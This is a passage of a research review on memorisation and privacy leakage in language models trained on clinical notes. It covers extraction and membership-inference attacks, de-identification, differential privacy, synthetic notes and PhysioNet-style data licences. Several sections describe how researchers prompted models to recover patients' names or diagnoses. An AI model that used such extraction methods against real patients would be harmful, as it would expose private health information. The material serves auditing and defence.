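Models can leak patients' names even when their task doesn't require writing them. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to write follow-up plans, using 26,306 German discharge summaries from an orthopaedics department in Munich. Patients' names appeared in the input but not in the plans. The attackers supplied the 50 tokens before a name, plus its first letter. A small Llama model completed the name correctly 91 times after fine-tuning, compared with 25 times before.

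The number of different names was 15 in both cases, despite the apparently large increase. Several larger models guessed fewer names correctly after fine-tuning than before. An untrained model can presumably get common German names right by luck once it has the first letter.

In the Munich experiments, how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the attack extracted it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the team made each training adjustment about ten times larger. This may not contradict the Stanford and MIT findings, because the model tested there was learning to predict every word of the notes, including the headers.

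### Models trained on coded records

Some models learn from sequences of diagnosis, drug and laboratory codes instead of text. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues tested one of these, EHRMamba2, in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025). The model was trained on the de-identified coded records in MIMIC-IV. Given only a patient's age, it predicted sensitive diagnoses little better than chance. Giving it the first 50 codes of a patient's record raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.74 for infectious diseases and from 0.62 to 0.75 for substance abuse. Membership inference found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data.

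The rise could reflect memorization or medical knowledge. The model predicted HIV from one prompt, but this was a reasonable inference because the prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. To test for memorization, the team changed only the patient's age. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model may be recalling one person. The team also flagged the case of a 48-year-old whose short record mentioned falls. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts, but drinking is a common cause of falls, so even this case is ambiguous.

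In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (November 2026), Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues tested for memorisation by attaching a random label, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 patient histories from MIMIC-IV. Medical knowledge cannot predict a random label, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have memorised it. Their model reached an AUROC of 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others, a weak but real effect. When they overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, it recovered the labels almost perfectly, which confirmed that the test could detect strong memorisation.

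The same team prompted a model trained without the labels with just enough of a history to single out one patient with depression. The model produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for patients in its training data and 16.8% for other patients, so there was no sign that it had memorised the diagnosis. This is reassuring for small models of coded data, but the model had only 49.5 million parameters, about 1/180 as many as the one in the Stanford and MIT study, and larger models tend to memorise more.

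### What changes when the training notes are de-identified

The prompt that worked so well in the Stanford and MIT study consisted almost entirely of identifiers. MIMIC-IV-Note replaces names and dates with underscores, so a model trained on it would have nothing to connect "Martin Graves" with the palpitations in his discharge summary. If the hospital had used surrogate names, the model might connect the palpitations with "Peter Lowell" instead. This protects Mr. Graves, but the model could wrongly associate a real Peter Lowell with the symptom.

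De-identification removes the identifiers normally used to find a patient but leaves much of the medical history. Someone who knows that a town's last ferry captain had palpitations could begin a note with those facts and see what the model adds. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in their 2026 paper on technical and legal protections. A user asks for a sample note about a woman in her 30s, seen at a named hospital in March 2024 with particular findings, and the model returns something close to a real patient's note. Safe Harbor de-identification would have removed the month from the training notes, so a real attack on a model trained on them would depend more on how unusual her findings were.

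The other danger is missed identifiers, which can multiply when doctors copy text from earlier notes into new ones (copy-forward). If de-identification software misses a name in one sentence, it will usually miss it in every pasted copy, so the name could appear many times in the model's training data.

A trained model adds little risk from people who can already download the notes, because searching the text for an identifying detail such as "ferry captain" is quicker and more reliable. It adds more risk when it is available to people who cannot read the notes. Extracting real patient information is harder for them, because the model can also write a convincing note about a patient who does not exist, and they have no original to check it against.

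Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model built on the general model Llama 2 with training data that included de-identified notes from MIMIC-III. After a prompt of 50 tokens, 15.3% of Me-LLaMA's outputs contained a run of 30 tokens from the original text, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2. This is good evidence that de-identification does not stop a model from memorising notes. It is weaker evidence about privacy because, unlike Ronaghi and colleagues, the team did not separate passages unique to one patient from templates.

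Membership inference also works on de-identified text. In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025), an attack with a low error rate identified 31% of the patients in a model's training data, and 26% when the names in that data had been replaced. The attack is less of a threat when few of the people tested were in the training data. If 100 of 10,000 people were in it and the attack wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would correctly identify 26 people and wrongly flag 99.

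Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) argues that replacing names does not protect notes from membership inference. An earlier study found the attack equally successful with real and replaced names, and concluded that the attack was a poor way to measure the benefit of replacing names. Both conclusions seem right. The attack tests whether a whole note was in the training data, and names are a small part of a note. But an attacker who already has the note learns only that the model was trained on it.

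A version of the Stanford and MIT test on de-identified notes is still missing, and Ronaghi and colleagues themselves call for one. A team could train one model on the original notes and another on the de-identified notes, then prompt both with details a neighbour might know about a patient, such as a job, an accident and a rare disease. Repeating the prompts for matched patients outside the training data would show how much of each model's output was guesswork. The team could also leave a known number of names in the de-identified notes to measure how quickly the risk of leakage grows as de-identification misses more names.

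### Reducing leakage from a trained model

Li and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before training, which is relatively simple. With clinical notes, the software has to compare passages as well as whole documents, because a copied history usually appears inside an otherwise new note. None of these experiments measured how much removing duplicates would help, and the Munich results suggest it would not be enough.

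Developers can also reduce memorisation by stopping training earlier. In the Yale experiment, accuracy on new patients peaked at the seventh pass over the data. By the tenth, accuracy had fallen and the share of outputs with copied text had risen from 7.5% to 11.6%. But memorisation had already increased substantially by the third or fourth pass, while the model was still improving, so stopping at peak accuracy does not eliminate it.

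Further training on other data does not reliably erase what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues compared the medical model Meditron before and after fine-tuning on exam questions. Of the clinical-guideline passages that at least one version reproduced, both reproduced 62% to 87%, depending on prompt length. The result might not hold for patient notes, but developers should not assume that fine-tuning erases them.

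Szep and colleagues tried more deliberate methods, including unlearning, which lowers the probability of chosen names after training. Another method trains the model to prefer text with the names masked. Both balanced privacy and performance more consistently than penalising names during training. Differential privacy did best in some tests but made training unstable. Unlearning also helped protect names outside its list, since the attack targeted different ones. Both methods still require developers to find many identifiers first, which they could usually remove from the training text instead.

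Restricting access to the weights limits who can attack a model and how. Anyone who downloads a model can query it without limit or record, and can use attacks that examine its internal calculations, which were the most effective in Jagannatha and colleagues' tests. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can limit queries, watch for suspicious ones and withdraw the model. This is only a partial defence, because the Stanford and MIT attack used only ordinary prompts.

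Keeping a model inside the hospital shuts out most outsiders, but the model can still mix up patients. In another hypothetical case from the 2026 paper by Tonekaboni and colleagues, a doctor writing a discharge note accepts an automatic suggestion that inserts a different patient's name and telephone number. This puts one patient's details in another's record without any attack on the model.

Before releasing a model, developers can test it for leakage by checking its outputs against the training notes, which they already have. Ronaghi and colleagues published their code, which other teams can adapt by listing the stock phrases in their own notes. A convincing test would compare training patients with matched patients whose notes were not used in training. It would also include a deliberately overtrained model, as Stibbe and colleagues did, to show that the method can detect leakage. Patients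 with rare diseases would need a separate check, and developers could start by reading every copied passage that appears in only one patient's notes.

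## Experiments with synthetic notes and differential privacy

A hospital could have a model write synthetic notes that resemble its real ones, and release those instead. The patients in the synthetic notes do not exist, so in principle nobody is exposed. Melamud and Shivade (2019) proposed this for discharge summaries in *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models*, because hospitals almost never shared even de-identified notes freely. The protection for real patients depends mainly on how much of their notes the model has seen.

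### How synthetic notes are made

One way to make synthetic notes is to train a language model on real notes and have it generate new ones. The new notes can match the hospital's style, but the model may memorise its training data. Melamud and Shivade measured this on de-identified MIMIC-III summaries by retraining their model without a particular note and recording the largest change in the probability it gave to any word of that note. A large change means that the model relies heavily on the note. Each test required training a new model, so they checked only 30 notes.

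Another method is to give an existing model all or part of a real note and ask for a new one. Chuang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Privacy amidst Innovation with Large Language Models*, tried this with 9,817 MIMIC-III summaries, after filling the blanks left by de-identification with invented, traceable identifiers. When the prompt contained the whole note, one model, Mistral 7B, repeated dates in 87% of its notes and locations in 85%. When the prompt contained only key phrases, the new notes repeated no names and almost no dates, but 30% still included a location. The key-phrase notes were slightly less useful than the real ones for training software to assign diagnoses, giving a precision of about 0.71 compared with 0.75.

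The safest method uses no patient records. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that invents a patient and a hospital stay, then uses a language model to write the notes. The public collection covers 70 invented patients with 20 to 50 notes each. *PARHAF, a human-authored corpus of clinical reports for fictitious patients in French* (2026) presents reports written by people instead. Such notes cannot leak a hospital's records, but their realism is limited by the writer's knowledge of hospital notes.

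### Membership tests on real and synthetic notes

In *De-identification is not always enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether synthetic notes written from key phrases were safer than the de-identified notes they were based on. They trained software to assign the 50 most frequent diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III, then used membership inference to identify the real notes its training data came from.

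With 8,066 de-identified notes, the attack's true-positive rate was 0.47 higher than its false-positive rate. An attacker judging an even mix of notes would be right 73.5% of the time. For the comparison with synthetic notes, the team used 4,033 notes and had GPT-3.5 write a new version of each.

| Training notes | F1 for diagnosis codes | Attacker's advantage | Attacker's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
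| De-identified | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic | 0.66–0.68 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.71–0.74 |

The attacker would be right 68.5% of the time with the de-identified notes and 66% to 67.5% with the synthetic ones. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that synthetic notes nearly as useful as real ones carry similar privacy risks.

That conclusion applies most clearly to their own method, which gave GPT-3.5 hundreds of phrases from a single real note, in their original order, so its output was close to a paraphrase. The attack was also a worst case, because the attacker could see the software's full prediction probabilities. It did not test whether someone reading the synthetic notes could identify the patients.

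### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a hospital releases. Suppose two collections, D and D′, are identical except that only D contains Mr. Graves's note. A randomised method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Under differential privacy, including a patient's note can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε (epsilon) times what it would be without the note, plus a small allowance, δ. The same limit applies to leaving the note out. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

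Suppose that, without his note, there is a 0.1% chance that the synthetic notes happen to mention a retired ferry captain with palpitations. Ignoring δ, the most that this chance could become with his note is:

- ε = 1: 2.72 × 0.1% ≈ 0.27%
- ε = 2: 7.39 × 0.1% ≈ 0.74%
- ε = 8: 2,981 × 0.1% ≈ 298%

At ε = 8, the formula would allow the release to mention the patient every time, because the calculated limit on that probability is above 100%. Actual leakage is usually far lower, but at this setting the evidence for safety has to come from tests, not the formula.

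Researchers try to keep the allowance δ well below 1/n for a collection of n notes, because a method that published each note in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With δ = 1/n, such a method would publish one complete note on average.

The promise also depends on what counts as one record. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, begins its advice on text with this choice. If the record is a note, a patient with five notes gets a much weaker promise, because the limits multiply:

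(e^ε)⁵ = e^(5ε)

At ε = 2, the factor is about 7 for one note but about 22,000 for the patient. MIMIC-IV-Note averages 2.3 discharge summaries per patient, and copy-forward can repeat the same details in several of them. Treating all of a patient's notes as one record would make the guarantee cover the whole patient, but reaching the same ε would take more noise.

Developers can add noise at different points, including during training. At each training step, the software limits how much each note can change the model's weights, then adds random noise to the combined change. Developers can then generate any number of notes with the finished model without weakening the privacy guarantee.

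Other methods add noise to the words of a real note. The software represents each word as a list of numbers, changes the numbers at random and substitutes a word whose numbers are close to the result. Each word has its own ε, and these add up across the note. By the simplest accounting, a 1,000-word note at ε = 8 per word has a total ε of 8,000. The same ε, applied per word, therefore gives a far weaker privacy guarantee than it does in training.

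### Replacing words in Dutch notes

*Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, April 2026) shows how much word replacement can damage a note. The researchers tested two word-replacement methods on 102 intensive care notes averaging about 1,050 words, at settings from ε = 8 to ε = 1,024. They applied the methods both to the raw notes and to versions from which other software had removed identifiers. To measure usefulness, they trained models on the results to label drugs and disorders, and to recognise when a drug had caused a disorder.

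| Version of the notes | F1, drugs and disorders | F1, drug–disorder relations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Identifiers removed by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Words replaced, ε = 8 | 0.02–0.19 | Too few examples left to train on |
| Words replaced, best result at any setting | 0.51 (ε = 512) | 0.33 (ε = 512) |

Even the low scores may overstate how well the model performed. In 16 of the 48 word-replacement tests on drugs and disorders, F1 was exactly 0.1854, which suggests that the model had learned to give the same answer every time.

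Word replacement alone did not hide identifiers reliably. At high ε, one method left about 76% of them in the text. Removing identifiers with a language model first and then replacing words kept leakage below 10%, and most of what remained was indirect, such as a department name. Language models alone leaked more than this combination. GPT-4o, the best of the five tested, missed 310 of 879 identifiers.

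Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee weakens above ε = 10. The text was most useful at ε = 512, so none of their settings combined usable notes with a meaningful guarantee. A collection of 102 notes is very small for training, and the noise might have done less damage with a larger one.

### Full-length notes with a formal guarantee

Adding noise during training has worked better. The strongest attempt at full-length notes is Term2Note, which Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*. It splits each note into up to six sections and extracts the medical terms from each. A small language model, trained with added noise on about 122,000 MIMIC-IV notes, then writes a new section from each set of terms. Another model picks the most fluent of several drafts.

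The terms need protection as well. In a large sample of MIMIC-IV, more than half of the notes contained a medical term that appeared in no other note. In sections such as medication, over 96% had a unique combination of terms. The most private version of Term2Note therefore adds noise to the terms too.

Wu and colleagues tested values of ε from 2 to 8. They trained software on the synthetic notes to sort real notes into 20 broad groups of diagnoses. The F1 was 0.52 to 0.55 in the most private version, compared with 0.57 for software trained on real notes. The size of this loss is uncertain because the test used only 204 notes and the scores did not fall steadily as privacy got stronger. When every diagnosis group counted equally, the AUC was 0.50 to 0.51, no better than guessing, compared with 0.59 with real notes. Much of the F1 may have come from learning which diagnoses are common.

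To test for leakage, the team planted five sets of invented personal details in the training notes, 100 times each. Without noise, the model reproduced three of the five sets, and at ε = 8 it reproduced none. This is encouraging, but the test used only five sets, and the formal guarantee covers a single note rather than a patient or a detail repeated 100 times.

*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) reported worse results on a harder task, predicting 50 separate diagnosis codes from MIMIC-III summaries. Models trained on private synthetic notes had an F1 of about 0.22 whether ε was 2, 4 or 6, while a model trained on real notes without noise reached 0.52. Training directly on real notes with noise gave 0.26 to 0.30. The best private result, 0.33, came from also training the model on the probabilities that a larger, privately trained model assigned to each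 diagnosis.

Membership inference did no better than chance against any of the differentially private models. It did only slightly better than chance against the model trained without noise (AUC 0.57), so there was little leakage for the noise to remove. A hospital that knows which task it wants a model to perform may therefore do better to train that model with differential privacy than to release synthetic notes.

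### Identifiers and patients that the noise does not protect

A differential privacy guarantee for a whole note does not stop a model from reproducing a particular name. Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, trained models on 1,304 notes and prompted them with key phrases from the same notes. At ε = 1, Llama 3.1 reproduced identifiers from an average of 27 notes, compared with 29 when trained without noise. The noise made more difference for GPT-2, cutting the number from 49 to 15.

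Some of these matches may have been guesses. In one case, the prompt gave a patient's workplace as "Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines", close to the "Alaska Air" in the real note. A model without access to the notes might have written the same.

The prompts were a much bigger source of leakage. They consisted of key phrases from real notes, so the noise added during training did not protect them. The researchers had removed known identifiers from these phrases, and when they skipped this step, the number of affected notes for Llama 3.1 at ε = 1 rose from 27 to 293.

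Some patients can also remain exposed in ways that average results don't show. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (September 2026), Sun, Schlegel and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell from a synthetic release if a particular real record had contributed to it. Their four datasets included 604 discharge summaries. Among summaries listing at least eight conditions, the attack's AUC was 0.77 without noise and 0.56 to 0.58 with it.

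Across the datasets, a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the leakage that remained after adding noise. Different records were exposed in different releases, and no feature of a record predicted whether it would be exposed, so a hospital could not solve the problem by removing unusual patients beforehand. It would have to test each release. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) likewise recommends checking individual patients as well as averages.

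The remaining leakage may be smaller than it looks, because Sun and colleagues tried 32 ways of scoring each record and reported the one that worked best. The best of 32 would probably exceed 0.5 by chance even if nothing had leaked.

### Where synthetic notes are useful

Synthetic notes work best for tasks that don't require learning anything new about real patients. Students can practise on them without credentials or a data use agreement. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) presents 13 projects that grew out of a university course, with the synthetic data and code available to anyone. A hospital can also load synthetic notes into a new records system, or plant names in them to test de-identification software, without the risk that a mistake will expose a real patient.

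These benefits are clearest for notes written without patient records. Synthetic versions of MIMIC notes still require credentialed access because PhysioNet's guidelines also cover derived data.

Synthetic notes also contain clinical errors. When two physicians reviewed notes from Term2Note, one found no problems in 45% of the sample, but the other found mistakes, such as a note that described omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, as an antibiotic. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) found that synthetic mental health records read coherently but lacked clinical detail and contained medication errors.

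Models make mistakes even when rephrasing real notes. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had small models rephrase 4.6 million MIMIC notes, a method they say "forfeits privacy protection". In a sample of long notes, Llama kept only 31% of the facts. Rephrasing the notes in short passages raised this to 79%, but more of the statements in the new notes were unsupported. The models also confused blood pressure with breathing rate and filled MIMIC's blanks with invented names and dates. A model trained on such notes could learn these errors.

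Rare diseases are the hardest case. Liu and colleagues found that adding rephrased notes to the real ones raised F1 for 391 rare diagnosis codes from 0.04 to 0.10. But the rephrased notes had no privacy guarantee, and the researchers already had the originals. Differential privacy makes such gains harder because it limits the influence of any one record, and a rare disease may appear in only one. At a strict setting, the synthetic notes must look almost the same whether or not that patient was in the data, so a model can learn very little about the disease from them. Researchers who study patients with rare diseases will probably still need the real notes.

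## What licences and data use agreements permit

Researchers who need real clinical notes must accept the terms on which a hospital or university shares them. These terms state what each user promises and what the provider can do if the user breaks a promise, but checking whether users comply requires audits.

### Four kinds of access

An open licence lets anyone copy and reuse a collection, usually on condition that they credit the source. A click-through agreement requires users to accept conditions on a web page before they download anything. Credentialed access adds identity checks and training. In a secure environment, users work on the operator's computers and take away only their results.

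| Arrangement | Who may enter | Do copies leave? | Commercial use | Redistribution | Who can enforce the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence (E3C) | Anyone | Yes | Allowed by E3C's licence, but not by all open licences | Allowed, with credit | The copyright holder |
| Click-through agreement (ReXGradient-160K) | Anyone who accepts the terms and gives contact details | Yes | Banned | Banned outside the user's research project | Harvard |
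| Credentialed access (MIMIC-IV-Note) | People who prove their identity, complete training and sign | Yes | Not mentioned, but scientific research only | Banned, even within a team | MIT |
| Secure environment | People the operator approves, often for one project | No | The operator decides | Banned | The operator |

Once a user has downloaded notes, the provider has little to rely on except the user's promise to follow the agreement. The operator of a secure environment can record what users do and lock them out while the data stay inside. Ford and colleagues relied on these controls when they estimated that an attacker's chance of getting access was close to zero. However, users depend on the operator's software, and the operator may not have enough computing power to train a large model. The operator also has to decide whether trained weights count as results that users may take away,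 because a model that has memorised notes could leak them outside the environment.

### The PhysioNet licence and agreement

MIMIC-IV-Note comes with a PhysioNet licence and a data use agreement, both version 1.5.0. The licence is a contract between the user and the MIT laboratory that runs PhysioNet. The agreement repeats most of the licence's terms in the first person.

Users promise not to try to identify any person or institution in the data. MIMIC's documentation names Beth Israel Deaconess, so the ban on identifying institutions mainly protects other places mentioned in the notes, such as a patient's previous clinic. Neither the licence nor the data use agreement makes an exception for safety testing. To repeat the NYU experiment on MIMIC, a researcher would need separate permission or would have to insert invented names first, as Lehman and colleagues did.

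Users also promise not to share access with anyone. According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, even members of the same research team or university class must each apply separately. Users must take "reasonable and prudent care" to keep the data secure, but the documents don't specify any measures, such as encryption.

A user who finds something that could identify a person must promptly email PhysioNet its exact location, a step missing from the published accounts of how MIMIC was de-identified. But neither the licence nor the data use agreement requires other users to replace the copies they already have.

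Under the licence, users agree to put the code behind their publications in an open repository, while under the PhysioNet agreement this applies only if they openly share their results. Open code matters more than usual here because readers cannot get the notes from a paper's authors and need their own access before they can run the code on them.

Either PhysioNet or the user can end the contract at any time, and the user's duties continue afterwards. But the contract doesn't require former users to delete their files, set a penalty for a breach or specify a court for disputes. PhysioNet can withdraw access, and any further remedy would depend on general contract law.

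### What "scientific research" means for a company

The licence permits only "lawful use in scientific research and no other". Neither document defines scientific research or mentions commercial use. The licence's opening sentence also refers to educational purposes, which the numbered terms leave out.

A company that tests several models on MIMIC notes and publishes the comparison is probably doing scientific research. Selling a model trained on the notes is probably not research, even if the training began as a research project. Using the notes privately to check a product before launch is harder to classify, because the work might follow the same method as an academic study but its purpose is to sell something. The duty to share code applies only when results are published, so a company that keeps its results private can keep its code private too.

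The terms also bind individuals, so each engineer at a company needs their own credentials. Neither document has a place for the employer to accept responsibility for what its engineers do.

Other projects address commercial use more directly. AI-READI (2025), a US diabetes data project, licenses its data for both commercial and research use, with strict requirements on security and on passing the data to others. BIMCV's *PADCHEST Dataset Research Use Agreement*, which covers Spanish chest X-rays and their reports, bans sale and requires anyone planning non-academic research to describe it and get approval first. Case-by-case approval takes staff time, but a company learns whether it may use the data before it invests in a model.

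### Online language models

The agreement doesn't mention language models, but PhysioNet has published a series of notices on how its ban on sharing access applies to them. In the first, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), PhysioNet told users not to send credentialed notes to OpenAI's API or paste them into ChatGPT, and suggested four alternatives: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through its cloud platform, and Anthropic's Claude. The notice is dated April 2023, before Google announced Gemini, so PhysioNet must have revised the list later.

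Users of the Microsoft service had to opt out of human review, in which staff may read prompts to look for abuse. PhysioNet told them to give as one reason that they had no right to let Microsoft process the data for this purpose. A Microsoft employee who read a note would be seeing the data without having signed the data use agreement.

By September 2025, PhysioNet had stopped recommending particular companies. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) requires that an outside service retain no data, not train on the data and not let staff review them. A service that stored prompts for 30 days would fail even if it never trained on them. PhysioNet also warns that a provider's promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because its systems may still log or temporarily store what users send. Researchers should not use a service they cannot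 fully verify.

PhysioNet's notice is not entirely consistent, because it describes sending data through an API as explicitly prohibited and then sets conditions for using APIs. Perhaps the two statements are compatible if a provider that neither keeps nor reads the data counts as a rented computer rather than a recipient, though PhysioNet doesn't give this explanation. In practice, the data's protection depends on a second contract, between the researcher and the provider, to which PhysioNet is not a party.

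Running models locally, as PhysioNet recommends, avoids the problem and may reduce performance only slightly. Du, Yu and colleagues (*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated consultations built from MIMIC-IV records. On the English version, the best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5, scored 69.4%, and the best closed model scored 68.3%. GLM-5 needs expensive hardware, but Qwen3.5-35B, which can run on a powerful workstation, scored 66.3%. Local models could compare less well on other tasks or against newer closed models.

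### Datasets and models derived from MIMIC

PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) require derived datasets and models to stay on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the source. Researchers who use "MIMIC" in a project's name should also add "Ext", for "extracted" or "extended".

PhysioNet's rules on derived models are guidelines, and the data use agreement itself never mentions derived work. Publishing a model that can reproduce passages from the notes gives strangers some access to them, which the agreement forbids. A user could argue that a model is not the data, and that argument is stronger for a model that has memorised nothing. The guidelines cover every derived model, so PhysioNet doesn't have to judge each one.

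Some researchers interpret the rule very cautiously. ECGBench's *MIMIC-IV-ECG* divides a MIMIC collection of heart recordings into training and test sets. The project doesn't publish the list of recordings in each set because that list would contain 800,035 study numbers and 161,352 patient numbers from a credentialed source. Instead, it publishes instructions that approved users can follow to generate the same list from their own copies of the data.

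Rewritten notes are also derived data. In *MIMIC-SR-ICD11*, Wu, Wang and Rus (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to turn MIMIC-IV-Note records into first-person accounts that sound like patients describing their symptoms, and they state that the accounts are for research use only. That label alone would not satisfy the 2024 guidance, which requires rewritten notes to be covered by the same agreement as the originals, however much the wording has changed.

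Developers have already released models through PhysioNet on these terms. *Medical AI Research Foundations* offers medical imaging models there under credentialed access. They are described as "open-source", although users need PhysioNet's approval to download them.

### Stanford's and Harvard's terms

Stanford AIMI offers the collections in *AIMI Shared Datasets*, including CheXpert Plus, free for non-commercial research, subject to each dataset's terms. Companies need a separate licence for commercial use.

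Stanford University's agreement for EchoNet-Pediatric, a collection of children's heart ultrasound videos, prohibits users from sharing the download link, even with colleagues, who must register separately. It also prohibits using the data to diagnose or treat patients. Users must report any re-identification immediately, and Stanford can order them to return every copy after a violation, even if someone else caused it. They must also cover Stanford's losses and legal fees if their use leads to a claim. PhysioNet's documents don't include the requirements to return copies or cover losses and fees. Stanford's terms for CheXpert Plus may differ from those for EchoNet-Pediatric.

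The EchoNet agreement also bans "derivative works" but doesn't specify whether a trained model is one. Read literally, the ban could forbid training models, which is the main purpose for which Stanford released the collection. It more likely targets edited copies of the videos, but a developer planning to publish model weights would need to ask Stanford.

Harvard Medical School's *ReXGradient-160K Non-Commercial Data Access and Use Agreement* requires users to check regularly for updates and destroy old versions, which PhysioNet's terms do not. If Harvard removed a surname from a report, every user would have to delete the copy that still contained it. Harvard can also ask users to certify that they have destroyed their data when the agreement ends.

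Another clause forbids users to download the whole collection, or more of it than their project needs. But according to the download page, users must join all the image files into a single archive before opening them, which seems to require downloading every image. If so, ordinary users must break the clause to use the data, and it is unlikely to restrain anyone.

Harvard's agreement does not mention trained models either, and Hugging Face lists models trained on ReXGradient-160K on the page that carries the agreement. BIMCV suggests that researchers who publish work based on PadChest share their code and model weights. Developers who train a model on chest X-ray reports could therefore be encouraged to share it publicly or required to restrict it to credentialed users, depending on which hospital's reports they used.

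### What a Creative Commons licence covers

Creative Commons licences are standard copyright permissions that anyone can attach to their work. CC BY, which E3C uses, lets people copy, adapt and sell the text if they credit its source. Other versions ban commercial use (NC), ban sharing altered copies (ND) or require adaptations to carry the same licence (SA). Journals choose different versions, so a company building a collection from published case reports may have to check each article.

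Some providers also use these licences for data taken directly from patients. The *Data Usage Policy* of TCIA, a US archive of cancer scans, allows commercial use of most of its collections under CC BY.

A copyright licence permits only what the copyright holder could otherwise forbid. The holder, usually the author or publisher, cannot waive the patient's privacy rights. CC BY 4.0 explicitly excludes privacy rights from the licence. If a doctor publishes a case report about a town's last ferry captain under CC BY, a company may copy the report and sell a model trained on it without infringing the doctor's copyright. But the licence does not show whether the captain agreed to the article or would have agreed to this use of it.

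The permission is also irrevocable. If the captain objected and the journal withdrew the article, people who already had copies could keep sharing them under the licence.

A data use agreement can forbid things that copyright law would not prevent, such as searching for a patient's name. But it binds only the people who accepted it. If a credentialed user posted MIMIC notes on a file-sharing site, MIT could act against that user, but a stranger who downloaded the notes would not be bound by the agreement. Patients don't sign these agreements either, so they may find it hard to enforce promises made to a university for their benefit.

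### Publishing a model trained on MIMIC-IV-Note

Suppose a university team fine-tunes an open-weight model on MIMIC-IV-Note to write discharge summaries and wants to publish the weights so hospitals can use them.

Everyone who handles the notes needs their own credentials, including an engineer who only prepares the files. The team can train on its own machines. A commercial fine-tuning service is harder to reconcile with PhysioNet's 2025 notice, because the provider has to store the training files at least until the job finishes. The 2023 notice mentioned Amazon's fine-tuning option favourably, so the team would need to ask PhysioNet which position now applies.

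Putting the finished weights on a public site such as Hugging Face would go against the 2024 guidance. The team could instead submit the model to PhysioNet, name MIMIC-IV-Note as its parent project and release it under the same agreement. But each hospital employee who downloaded the model would then need credentials and could use it only for scientific research. The team could not use it as intended, to write summaries for current patients, because that is medical care.

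Publishing only an adapter, a small file of changes that users apply to the original model, doesn't help, because those changes are what the model learned from the notes. The guidance doesn't specify whether the team would be sharing a model if it kept the weights on its own server and let outsiders send prompts. A cautious team would assume so, because Ronaghi and colleagues recovered training text with ordinary prompts.

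PhysioNet's rule makes no exception for models that pass tests for leaks. The rule seems too strict for a model trained with strong differential privacy, or for a small one that outputs only diagnosis codes. It is a reasonable default for models that write text, since Me-LLaMA had memorised passages from de-identified MIMIC notes.

The team can publish its training code without restriction, and the agreement requires it to do so if it publishes results. Credentialed researchers could then rebuild the model. A hospital could also run the code on its own notes and use the resulting model for patient care without having to follow PhysioNet's terms.

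### The case for credentialing and its costs

PhysioNet also has a "restricted" tier for less sensitive data, whose agreement opens with the same five promises. For credentialed access, PhysioNet also identifies each user, contacts a referee and sees proof of training. These checks can't stop a determined user from copying files, but someone PhysioNet can name has more to lose than an anonymous downloader. The checks also give PhysioNet a list of people to contact if a leaked identifier turns up.

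The training is free for applicants who register as MIT affiliates. People outside universities can also get credentials. Burkin, for example, is an independent researcher who tested his toolkit on MIMIC notes.

The main drawback is the wait. PhysioNet didn't estimate how long it would be when it announced the June 2026 delays. It said it would handle applications in the order they arrived, and asked applicants to add an institutional or educational email address, send the full training report rather than the certificate, and remind their referees to reply. A delay of a few months could take up most of a student's project, though it might not matter to an established laboratory. Because every member of a team must apply, one slow referee can hold up the work. A long queue also makes it more tempting to borrow a colleague's copy, which the agreement forbids.

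Country-based access limits shut out some researchers. Roger Mark, who co-founded PhysioNet, wanted data to be available to "essentially the entire world community of research people".

Approved users can get the notes easily, either by working with MIMIC in the cloud, as MIT recommends, or by downloading it. Software that PhysioNet released in November 2026 lets them sign in once and copy credentialed data to a remote server or computing cluster. It also shows applicants which steps they still have to complete, though it can't speed up the review. While they wait, applicants can write and test their code on synthetic notes, then run it on the real ones after approval.

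## Audits of reuse and recorded incidents

Some evidence of what users do with data after signing an agreement comes from audits, in which researchers check large numbers of public datasets, and some comes from institutions' own accounts of misuse. Three recent audits cover AI datasets in general or medical images. None gives a separate figure for clinical notes, so they can only suggest what may happen to notes after release.

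### From dataset to model to application

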